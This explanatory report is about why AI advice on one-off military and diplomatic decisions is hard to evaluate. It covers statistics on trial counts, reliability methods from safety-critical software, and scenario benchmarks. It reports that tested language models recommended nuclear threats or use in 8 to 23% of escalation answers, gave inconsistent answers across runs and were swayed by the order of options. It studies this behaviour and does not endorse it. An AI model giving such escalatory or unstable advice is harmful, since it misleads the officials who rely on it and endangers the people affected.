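# Evaluating AI advice on diplomatic and military decisions that happen only once

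## What counts as a decision that cannot be repeated?

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems as advisers on military and diplomatic decisions. A commander's staff might ask whether striking fuel depots or command posts first would end a campaign sooner. A delegation at peace talks might ask whether to give up part of a proposed ceasefire line in exchange for the right to monitor the other side's withdrawal. Once they have chosen, neither the commander nor the delegation will learn what the other choice would have brought, or face the same choice again. This makes the advice harder to evaluate than an AI system's reading of an X-ray, which a later biopsy often confirms or refutes.

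Some uses of this kind already exist. In November 2025, US Space Command gathered more than 70 leaders to try out AI tools on its 2026 campaign order (Oxford, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*, 2026). Four teams drafted options with three tools, and staff then verified the output. Press accounts of the 2026 campaign against Iran, including Mint's *How AI is turbocharging the war in Iran*, report that AI helped pick targets and plan missions. States are also adding AI to the tools they use for diplomacy, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), a white paper by a Harvard study group on AI in crisis diplomacy.

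### What an advisory system delivers

An advisory system is an AI system that gives assessments, options or recommendations to the person making a decision. Militaries call it a decision-support system. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines such systems as computerised tools that present information relevant to a decision or propose options for reaching a goal.

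The outputs differ in how fully anyone can check them. In the ceasefire case, a summary would report what the other side has said about monitors, and an evaluator could compare it with the transcripts. A forecast would give the probability that a ceasefire with monitors survives its first year. If the delegation takes the trade, an evaluator could see after a year whether the ceasefire survived. A list of options might include a smaller concession that nobody in the delegation had considered, and an expert could judge whether it is feasible. A recommendation to take the trade is harder to check because it depends on forecasts for both choices, one of which can never be tested, and on a view of what the ground is worth.

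In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed a largely American sample of military systems and sorted their proposed uses into situational awareness, planning and prediction. Prediction includes estimating the chance that a course of action (a plan option that staff put before a commander for comparison with others) will succeed. Vendors often advertised a single product for several of these uses. Experimental systems also write the options themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, which generates multiple courses of action for a commander and staff.

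People still make the decision, at least formally. The ICRC holds that international humanitarian law requires humans to make the legal judgements, such as whether the civilian harm expected from an attack would be excessive in relation to its military advantage. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post in which US Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. This makes AI advice a little harder still to evaluate, because a campaign may go well after the commander ignores the advice, or badly after the staff misreads it.

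### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

A decision is one-off if nobody can repeat it under the same conditions, nobody can observe what the rejected options would have led to, and no other cases are similar enough to stand in for that missing evidence. The third condition is needed because almost every decision meets the first two, taken literally. For example, no two artillery strikes happen in the same weather against the same crew, but armies still learn from other strikes which shells work.

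The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave an account of the problem that applies well here. Let *u* be the thing acted on, *t* and *c* two possible actions, and *Y* a measure of the result. Then *Y*ₜ(*u*) is the result if *u* receives *t*, *Y*꜀(*u*) is the result if the same *u* receives *c*, and the effect of choosing *t* over *c* is the difference:

*Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*)

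In the targeting example, *u* is this particular war, *t* is striking the depots first, *c* is striking the command posts first, and *Y* is the number of days until the fighting stops. Suppose the war would last 60 days under *t* and 90 under *c*. Striking the depots first then shortens the war by 30 days, but a staff that chose the depots sees only the 60. It cannot tell whether the advice shortened the war by a month, made no difference or lengthened it by three weeks. Nobody can observe both values on the same unit, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." The missing value is the counterfactual, what would have happened if the commander had chosen the other option.

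Nothing in this is peculiar to war. One of Holland's own examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and whose score under the standard programme nobody will ever know. He describes two ways round the problem. What he calls the scientific solution is to assume that the unit behaves the same way each time, as people do when they test a light switch by flicking it. This requires that the result of an action does not depend on when it happens, and that an earlier trial leaves no trace on a later one. The statistical solution is to give *t* to some units and *c* to others and compare the averages:

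*T* = E(*Y*ₜ) − E(*Y*꜀)

Here E is the average over the whole population of units. A school can use *T* to see which programme does better on average, but not to learn the effect on any one pupil. Both solutions rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. These assumptions are often reasonable for arithmetic lessons and light switches, but much less so for the aim of a military campaign.

The statistical solution needs many cases, and few exist. Probasco and colleagues note that the record of an event such as an uprising holds hundreds of instances at most, while weather forecasters have orders of magnitude more to learn from. Campaigns in which a government chose between two comparable groups of targets must be rarer still. Governments also had reasons for the choices they made in these cases. A commander who struck fuel depots probably faced an enemy who was short of fuel, so a simple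 comparison of average outcomes would attribute to the choice an effect that was partly due to the circumstances. Military modellers have long faced this difficulty. Citing a 2022 literature review, Probasco and colleagues report that few models of tactics or operations, other than those built on physics, have ever been adequately validated, and that commanders get them anyway as an aid to thinking.

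It is also unclear which past cases to count. Suppose a ceasefire with outside monitors is being negotiated in a war over territory. Suppose also (the figures are invented) that 70% of past ceasefires with outside monitors lasted five years, but only 40% of ceasefires in wars over territory did. An evaluator could count only the ceasefires that fit both descriptions, but might find just six. Each further detail makes the group more similar to the present case but smaller.

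Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) writes that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. Many philosophers had treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies within a class of cases. Hájek argues that the rival interpretations have their own versions of the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain that belief. An adviser who says "70% is simply my judgement" therefore still faces the question of which considerations should constrain that judgement.

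The wording of a forecast can at least show which class of past cases the forecast relies on. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90% chance of an uprising with one that says unrest followed in 90% of the cases where certain indicators were present. Only the second display lets a reader object that the present country does not resemble those cases.

The scientific solution fails for a different reason, which is that an opponent, unlike a light switch, remembers what was done to it. An army that has lost its depots once will disperse its fuel, and a delegation that sees its counterpart eager for monitoring rights will demand more in return. The ICRC warns that adversaries behave in deliberately unpredictable and deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete. Probasco and colleagues use two games to describe the uncertainty that remains. Repeated flips of a fair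 coin will show that heads comes up half the time, but they do not help predict the next flip. In rock, paper, scissors, no amount of data removes the uncertainty about the next move. Rock, paper, scissors is arguably worse for an evaluator, because the frequencies can also shift once the opponent notices that somebody is using them. A success rate from last year's talks may therefore be out of date.

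Even seeing both outcomes in full would not always settle which choice was better, because the parties may disagree on what a good outcome is. Holland's formula defines an effect only relative to some measure *Y*, which somebody has to choose. The depots may be the better choice if *Y* is the number of days until the fighting stops, and the command posts if it is the number of civilians who freeze the following winter. Within one delegation, the general may judge the outcome by how much defensible ground is held, and the foreign minister by how many years pass before the next war. Data from more cases would not resolve this kind of disagreement.

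### Which parts of a task repeat

These obstacles seldom apply to a whole task, because most military and diplomatic work combines one-off parts with parts that people repeat many times. An analyst, or a system that helps one, may classify thousands of vehicles in aerial images. For many of these images, testers have a ground truth, a known correct answer they can use to score an output. They can then build a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI models.

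A single piece of advice may contain both repeatable and unrepeatable parts. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The 85% can be tested for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 85 of every 100 vehicles that the system labels as tanks with 85% confidence should turn out to be tanks. The advice to use artillery is harder to score, although armies fire on many vehicles and can compare average outcomes. No comparable record exists for the claim that destroying this enemy's tanks will bring its government to the negotiating table.

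The planning of an air campaign shows where the division between repeatable and unrepeatable decisions tends to fall. Most Western armed forces have an operational level of command that translates strategic objectives into tactical actions, as Hochfellner (2026) explains in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*. At the strategic level above it, leaders choose political aims and the means and risks they will accept for them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the US system for planning air strikes, which takes 72 hours from guidance to execution and issues an order for each 24-hour period. One cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets, about as many as there are cases in the entire historical record of uprisings. Planners match each target to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft, and each aircraft to a crew and a refuelling plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare this scheduling to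 the way delivery companies route parcels. They leave aside the cycle's first stage, "Objectives & Guidance", which they class as primarily strategic planning. Although that stage is formally part of every cycle, leaders do not choose the purpose of the war again each time.

The two tasks from the opening divide roughly as follows.

| Task | Repeatable parts | One-off parts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which targets to strike first in a campaign | Recognising vehicles and buildings in images; matching weapons to targets; scheduling aircraft; estimating damage after a strike | Choosing the aim of the campaign; judging which losses would make this enemy stop fighting; deciding how much risk to civilians the aim can justify |
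| Trading part of a ceasefire line for monitoring rights | Translating and summarising proposals; finding contradictions between drafts; retrieving the terms of past ceasefires; listing the villages that a new line would transfer | Deciding what the ground is worth; judging whether this opponent would honour the monitoring terms; choosing when to make the offer |

The boundary depends on conditions as well as on the kind of work. Probasco and colleagues point out that a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, because the landscape differs. Recognising buildings is repeatable, but a test in one place is evidence about another only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, which is Holland's assumption again. The division also affects how much to delegate. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that machines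 may be able to replace human decision-makers where the problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, which describes the middle column far better than the last one.

An AI system can score well on the repeatable parts of a decision and still give bad advice overall. It might correctly identify every fuel depot in a country but be wrong to recommend striking them. For the one-off parts, an evaluator has to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality of the real decision. Some proxies are weak, such as the number of options a team produces. According to Oxford, one team at the Space Command event produced more options than the others, but a long list may contain nothing worth doing.

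A proxy's usefulness depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Probasco and colleagues take an example from Herodotus, in which King Croesus asked an oracle whether he should march against the Persians. The oracle answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He marched, and the empire he destroyed was his own. A test of forecasting accuracy would have given the oracle a perfect score, but it would not have measured whether the oracle advised Croesus well on going to war.

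## How many trials would direct testing need?

The most direct way to evaluate an adviser would be to follow its advice many times and count how often things went well, which is impossible for a decision that happens only once. Even if each decision could be marked as a success or a failure, all decisions had the same failure rate *p*, and their outcomes were independent, a government would make far too few decisions to learn much.

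### What a clean record shows

The chance that one piece of advice works out is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* pieces in a row work out is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An adviser that fails half the time would get through five decisions without a failure only about 3% of the time, so five good results are fair evidence against an adviser that bad. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean record, statisticians look for the *p* at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

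(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this limit to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. The table also shows how long the trials would take a government that faces ten comparable decisions a year, an assumed and probably generous figure.

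| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed | Time at ten decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 years |
| 1% | 299 | 30 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3,000 years |

After five successes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 45%. To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one does.

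As with the model trained on images of Houston, the result carries over only to similar cases. An adviser that made 299 good recommendations on border incidents might still fail most of the time on ceasefires.

### Telling two advisers apart

A government may care less about an adviser's failure rate than about whether the adviser does better than the present staff. Suppose the staff's plans succeed 60% of the time and an AI system's plans would succeed 70% of the time. An evaluator assigns each decision at random to one or the other and compares the success rates. By convention, the trial should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two success rates and *p̄* for their average, the number of decisions needed in each arm is approximately

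*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 356 decisions per arm, or 712 in all. At ten decisions a year, the trial would last about 71 years. If the AI system's plans succeeded 90% of the time, the trial would need only 32 decisions per arm, but would still last more than six years.

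Small differences between low failure rates are even harder to detect. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to detect a fall in the rate of harmful output from 1% to 0.5%, even with a test that looks only for a decrease. Putting an upper bound of 1% on one model's rate takes 299 prompts. The comparison needs more prompts because chance affects both counts and the two rates differ by only half a percentage point.

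On a benchmark, an evaluator can save trials by giving both advisers the same questions. This does not work for real decisions, because the government can follow only one adviser when the two disagree.

### How much the starting belief matters

Nobody waits 71 years to form an opinion of an adviser. Suppose a ministry has followed an AI system's advice five times and all five decisions turned out well. Bayesian statistics describes how far this should change the ministry's mind. The ministry starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the system's success rate before any results are in, and updates it with each result. A common choice is the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which is convenient because *a* and *b* behave like earlier successes and failures. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the average estimate of the success rate is

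(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

An official who considers every success rate equally likely starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). After the five good outcomes, this official estimates a success rate of 6/7, or 0.86, and can be 95% sure that the true rate is above 0.61. A more sceptical colleague, who thinks such advice is usually right about half the time, starts from Beta(5, 5). After the same five outcomes, the colleague's estimate is 10/15, or 0.67, with a 95% lower bound of 0.46. Most of the difference comes from what they believed beforehand, and five results are too few to bring their estimates close together. Even the more optimistic official should expect a 50% chance that at least one of the next six decisions goes badly.

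An evaluator can also measure the strength of the evidence separately from any prior belief by comparing how probable the results are under each hypothesis. Five successes in a row are (0.7/0.6)⁵, or about 2.2, times as probable from an adviser that succeeds 70% of the time as from one that succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who began with even odds between the two would then put the probability that the adviser is the better one at 68%.

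The strength of evidence needed depends on the starting odds and the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, and who regards deploying the worse model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator should ask for 915 clean prompts. By the same formula, a regulator who starts at ten to one in favour of the safer model needs only 458.

### Why variants of a scenario add little

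One reply is that an AI system, unlike a general, can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. Testers could write 50 crisis scenarios and produce 20 versions of each by changing the countries' names, the order of the facts or the wording of the question. The resulting 1,000 prompts would be well above the 299 needed to put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

The trouble is that a model that misjudges one version of a scenario will probably misjudge the others. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation in scores that is due to differences between scenarios. If ρ is 0, the versions are as good as separate scenarios. If it is 1, every version of a scenario gets the same score, and 19 of the 20 are wasted. With *m* versions of each scenario, the variance of the average score grows by a factor that Kish introduced for surveys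 in 1965 and called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 20 versions per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect, so the interval here is about 3.2 times as wide as it would be with 1,000 independent prompts. The testers would do better to write more scenarios than more versions of each one. With 200 versions per scenario, they would have 10,000 prompts equivalent to only 99.5 independent ones, and no number of versions could bring that total above 100.

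The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but measured correlations can also greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. The same problem arises when researchers run one prompt many times, as they have done with nuclear-policy scenarios. Repetition shows how much a model's answer varies between runs, but it does not add scenarios.

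Standard methods can correct for the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that treat each group of related questions as a cluster, so that a group whose scores always agree counts as a single observation. These methods need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50, below which the usual corrections tend to understate the uncertainty. Comparisons between models are more precise when every model answers the same prompts, as in *Who Gets Named*, because each prompt serves as its own control. A set of 50 scenarios may therefore be enough to rank two models on those scenarios but too few to estimate reliably how often either would fail on new ones.

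Before counting trials, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one trial, because a new trial must start with no shared history. Similarly, if an air force carries out 400 strikes on the theory that a fuel shortage will make the enemy negotiate, it gets 400 results on whether the bombs hit but only one on whether the theory was right.

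### The same argument in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software whose failure could kill people. Civil aviation requires certain systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to verify such a figure by running the software and watching for failures. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single failure would take about 10 billion hours to appear on average, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years.

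Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a program has run for *t* hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have more or less expected them before the test.

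An acceptable diplomatic adviser can be wrong far more often than once in a billion decisions, but far fewer trials are available for testing it. Butler and Finelli note that very reliable software can be tested in a reasonable time if it is used rarely and runs quickly. For a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. An adviser on ceasefires is used about that rarely, but testers would have nothing to check a proposed ceasefire line against, so they couldn't determine whether the answer was correct.

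Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts now limited what those tests could show, such as whether the test oracle (whatever decides if an output is right) could be trusted. They also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much one can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

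Another way to avoid running so many trials might be to have several systems vote. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. AI models trained on much the same text presumably share some blind spots too, so agreement among three of them should not count as three independent opinions.

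### Conservative Bayesian inference

If tests alone cannot support a strong claim, some of the support has to come from prior belief, which the evaluator must then defend. Few people can honestly state a whole probability distribution over failure rates. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 50% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%." Many priors fit this statement, so the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable answer after the test results are taken into account.

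Suppose the assessor with this belief wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. The least favourable prior puts half the probability at exactly 1%, the worst rate the belief allows for a good system, and half just above 5%, where a system that misses the target is most likely to pass the tests. Each clean trial multiplies the odds in favour of the good system by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Five clean trials raise the assessor's confidence from 50% to 55%, and reaching 95% takes 72. An assessor who starts at 80% needs 38 clean trials.

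This caution can require many more trials. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the method with an ordinary uniform prior. Under the uniform prior, a program must handle 4,602 demands without failure before an assessor can be 99% confident that it will handle the next 46. When they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three bands of failure rates, and take the worst case, the number rises to 46,861.

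The method also keeps several assumptions from the start of this section. Someone still has to score each trial, and the trials must resemble the cases in which people will use the system. The basic version treats the trials as independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the result considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may be correlated. It also cites earlier work on self-driving cars, which found that in some circumstances no amount of road testing would demonstrate the required safety. Most importantly, the partial belief needs its own justification. For a reactor's shutdown software, an assessor might point to a formal analysis of the code and years of use elsewhere. It is hard to name comparable evidence for the claim that a language model's advice on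 ceasefires fails at most 1% of the time.

### When the model changes

All of these calculations also assume that the system stays the same throughout the trials. AI developers replace their models often, and one version's results may not apply to the next. Littlewood and Strigini note that even in ordinary software, a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident that it has not seems to be another long run without failures.

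*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that carrying over an old version's record can make an assessor too optimistic about the new version, even if the new version is certain to be better. Suppose, in an invented example, that the old version was equally likely to be a system that never fails or one that fails half the time. The developer has improved the bad case, so the new version either never fails or fails one time in ten. It then passes ten trials. An assessor who reuses the beliefs about the old version will estimate a failure rate of 0.05%, because a system that fails half the time would almost certainly have failed at least one of the ten trials. The correct estimate is 2.6%, about fifty times as high, because a system that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

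Restarting the count from zero avoids this error, but it is not always cautious, because it also erases the failure when a developer replaces a model for giving bad advice. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that found it more conservative to keep the whole record and assume the repair changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, one failure then raises the requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229. Either way, the trials take longer than the model is likely to stay in use. A government that faces ten comparable decisions a year will average fewer than one in the 30 days that the Pentagon allows for deploying a new model.

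## What do scenario benchmarks measure when there is no correct answer?

Testers can record what an AI model recommends even for decisions that happen only once, where nobody can count its successes. In a scenario benchmark, they describe an invented crisis, offer a fixed set of responses and count how often the model picks each one, without marking any as correct. The aim is to find the model's tendencies, which are patterns in its choices that persist when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options. Before relying on a model, a foreign ministry might want to know whether it tends to recommend force, even if the ministry's officials disagree about how much force is right.

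The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, have built two benchmarks of this kind. For the first, described in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) varied the countries in 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They put the resulting 66,473 questions to seven models, which newer ones have since replaced. The models differed widely. In escalation scenarios with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to use force about 17% of the time and a small Llama model about 45%, according to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Jensen and colleagues state that the benchmark has no ground truth, because the right choice in international affairs is often subjective and open to debate. A lower rate of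 choosing force therefore doesn't mean that a model made fewer errors or showed better judgement.

### From 151 scenarios to 380,560 answers

The second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), deals only with nuclear policy. It covers four kinds of decision, or domains. Escalation, how far a state should go in a crisis, has 76 scenarios. The other three have 25 each: whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement, how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme (non-proliferation), and whether to seek nuclear weapons (proliferation). Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, drawing on published research and datasets of past crises, and other experts reviewed them.

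Each scenario is a template. In one, a state called "Actor A" faces threats from several neighbours, and its soldiers and scientists are pressing for a nuclear weapon. The researchers replace "Actor A" with a real state, such as Japan, and add a sentence saying that some officials object because the plan violates the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model then recommends for or against building the weapon.

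Escalation prompts offer five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. They come in three versions, one of which has no added sentences. The other two warn that the state's survival is in danger, then raise a nuclear strike as a possible response, strategic in one version and tactical in the other. With all the substitutions and additions, the 151 scenarios become 9,514 prompts.

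Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers, each with a short written reason. The researchers shuffled the options on every run, then matched each chosen letter to its option. When ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered "B" to the question about Japan, "B" happened to stand for not building the weapon.

### What the models chose

The main measure of escalation is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers average this rate across scenarios, giving each scenario equal weight regardless of its number of prompts. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are shares of answers and the last two are shares of prompts.

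| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five runs identical | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
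| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |

The rate ranges from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and almost all of it consists of threats. Forcefulness or restraint in one domain does not necessarily carry over to others. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but rejected cooperation on arms control in 69%, second only to GLM. Every model advised against seeking nuclear weapons in about 99% of answers or more, so that domain would not help a ministry choose between them.

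The models chose nuclear options much more often when advising some states than others. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 31% when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. GLM's rates were 55% and 13%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude did so for Pakistan.

In the 2025 benchmark, the models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, the United States had the lowest rate of the nine nuclear-armed states, and Russia's was 17%. The scenarios, options and models all changed between the two studies, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. A ministry that finds a bias for or against a country in one benchmark can't safely assume that it will appear in another.

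### How often the answers changed

All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, some runs recommended a nuclear threat or strike and others did not, and on 11%, the five answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. The answers still matched more often than chance would predict. If DeepSeek, the least consistent model, had drawn each answer at random in proportion to its overall choices, all five would have matched about 1% of the time, compared with the 25% that Jensen and colleagues observed. But an official who asks once cannot tell whether asking again would produce the same advice.

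The share of identical runs is easy to understand, but it favours a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this. Here, the five runs play the part of five raters:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two runs of the same prompt. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two answers drawn from anywhere in the model's results. Alpha is 1 if all the runs of each prompt agree, and 0 if they agree no more than answers to unrelated prompts do.

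Suppose a model answers one prompt with "no escalation" four times and a nuclear threat once. Five answers make ten pairs, and four of them disagree, so the disagreement for that prompt is 0.4. If disagreement averages 0.2 across all prompts, and two answers drawn at random from all the answers disagree 60% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or 0.67.

The researchers also have to decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. When there are only two options, any difference counts as 1. For intervention against a nuclear programme, where the options run from none to high, the distance between two options depends on how many answers fall on them and between them. For escalation, the researchers group the options into three tiers (none, conventional and nuclear) and count only differences between tiers, so a model that recommends threatening a nuclear strike in one run and launching one in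 the next counts as consistent. By this looser standard, the five runs agree on 53% of escalation prompts instead of 43%.

Alpha can also mislead when a model's answers hardly ever vary. If a model answers 100 prompts five times each and gives one stray answer among the 500, alpha is exactly 0, although 99.8% of its answers are the same. Without the stray answer, both *D*ₒ and *D*ₑ are 0 and alpha has no value. This happened with Claude, ERNIE and Gemini, which advised against seeking nuclear weapons every time. It therefore helps to report the plain share of identical runs alongside alpha.

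### How much depends on the format

On each new run, the model generates a fresh answer and the options appear in a new order. To see whether the order matters, the researchers counted how often each model chose each position. A model that ignored the order would pick the second of two options half the time. In the arms-control domain, Gemini did almost exactly that, but GPT picked the second option 62% of the time, Qwen 63% and Llama 65%. Llama would reach 65% if it chose the second option automatically in about 30% of cases and judged the content in the rest.

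An earlier version of the study shows how the order of the options can affect a result. It tested seven models, kept the options in a fixed order and asked them to answer with a single letter. "Cooperate" was always the second of the two arms-control options, and Llama chose it 64% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the options, the figure fell to 52%.

The consistency ranking changed even more. In the earlier version, Llama had the highest alpha for escalation, 0.963, and Gemini had the second lowest, 0.714. In the revised version, Gemini gave the most consistent answers and Llama came sixth of eight. A model that favours a particular place in the list of options will look consistent if the same option is always listed there. Shuffling the options may not explain the whole reversal, because the revised test also required models to give reasons and used a different measure of disagreement.

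The effect of the added sentences also differed between the two versions. In the earlier version, the warning about survival and the mention of a strategic strike raised Gemini's nuclear-option rate from 4% to 21%. In the revised version, the rate was 13% with or without them. They did raise DeepSeek's rate by 8 percentage points and GPT's and GLM's by 4 each. A finding that alarming language easily sways a model may therefore hold only for one way of asking the question.

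The earlier analysis treated every answer as independent and found significant differences in 77 of 84 comparisons between pairs of models. The revised analysis treats the scenario as the unit, to account for correlation between versions of the same scenario, and finds significant differences in 42 of 112 comparisons. Most of these (27) are in escalation.

### What a contradiction proves

Inconsistent answers can reveal mistakes even without an answer key. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates this with a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team cannot win without surviving the group stage, so at least one forecast must be wrong, although nobody can yet say which.

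In general, a tester looks for inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on that satisfy some relation *P*, where *P* guarantees that the correct answers satisfy another relation *Q*. A model *f* is consistent if its own answers always satisfy *Q* too:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. One violation proves that the model is wrong somewhere, but proving that there are no violations is usually very hard. Fluri and colleagues found violations in every field they tried. For example, GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would be worse in a later year than in an earlier one, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

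Similar checks are possible for military and diplomatic advice. An adviser should not rate a ceasefire as more likely to last five years than to last one. An adviser that ranks fuel depots above command posts, and command posts above bridges, should also rank fuel depots above bridges. Testers could run thousands of these checks before a war or negotiation begins, since none requires knowing how the decision turned out.

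But these checks are fair only if the assumed relation between the correct answers holds, and it does not hold for every variation in the nuclear benchmark. Shuffling the options is a fair check, because their order cannot affect which one is best. Replacing the United States with North Korea is not a fair check, because the two states have different forces and allies and may need different advice. The two added sentences are harder to classify. A warning that the state's survival is in danger gives the model new information about the crisis, whereas a remark that some officials favour a nuclear strike gives it much less. Jensen and colleagues always add both sentences together, so we cannot tell from their results which one changed the models' answers.

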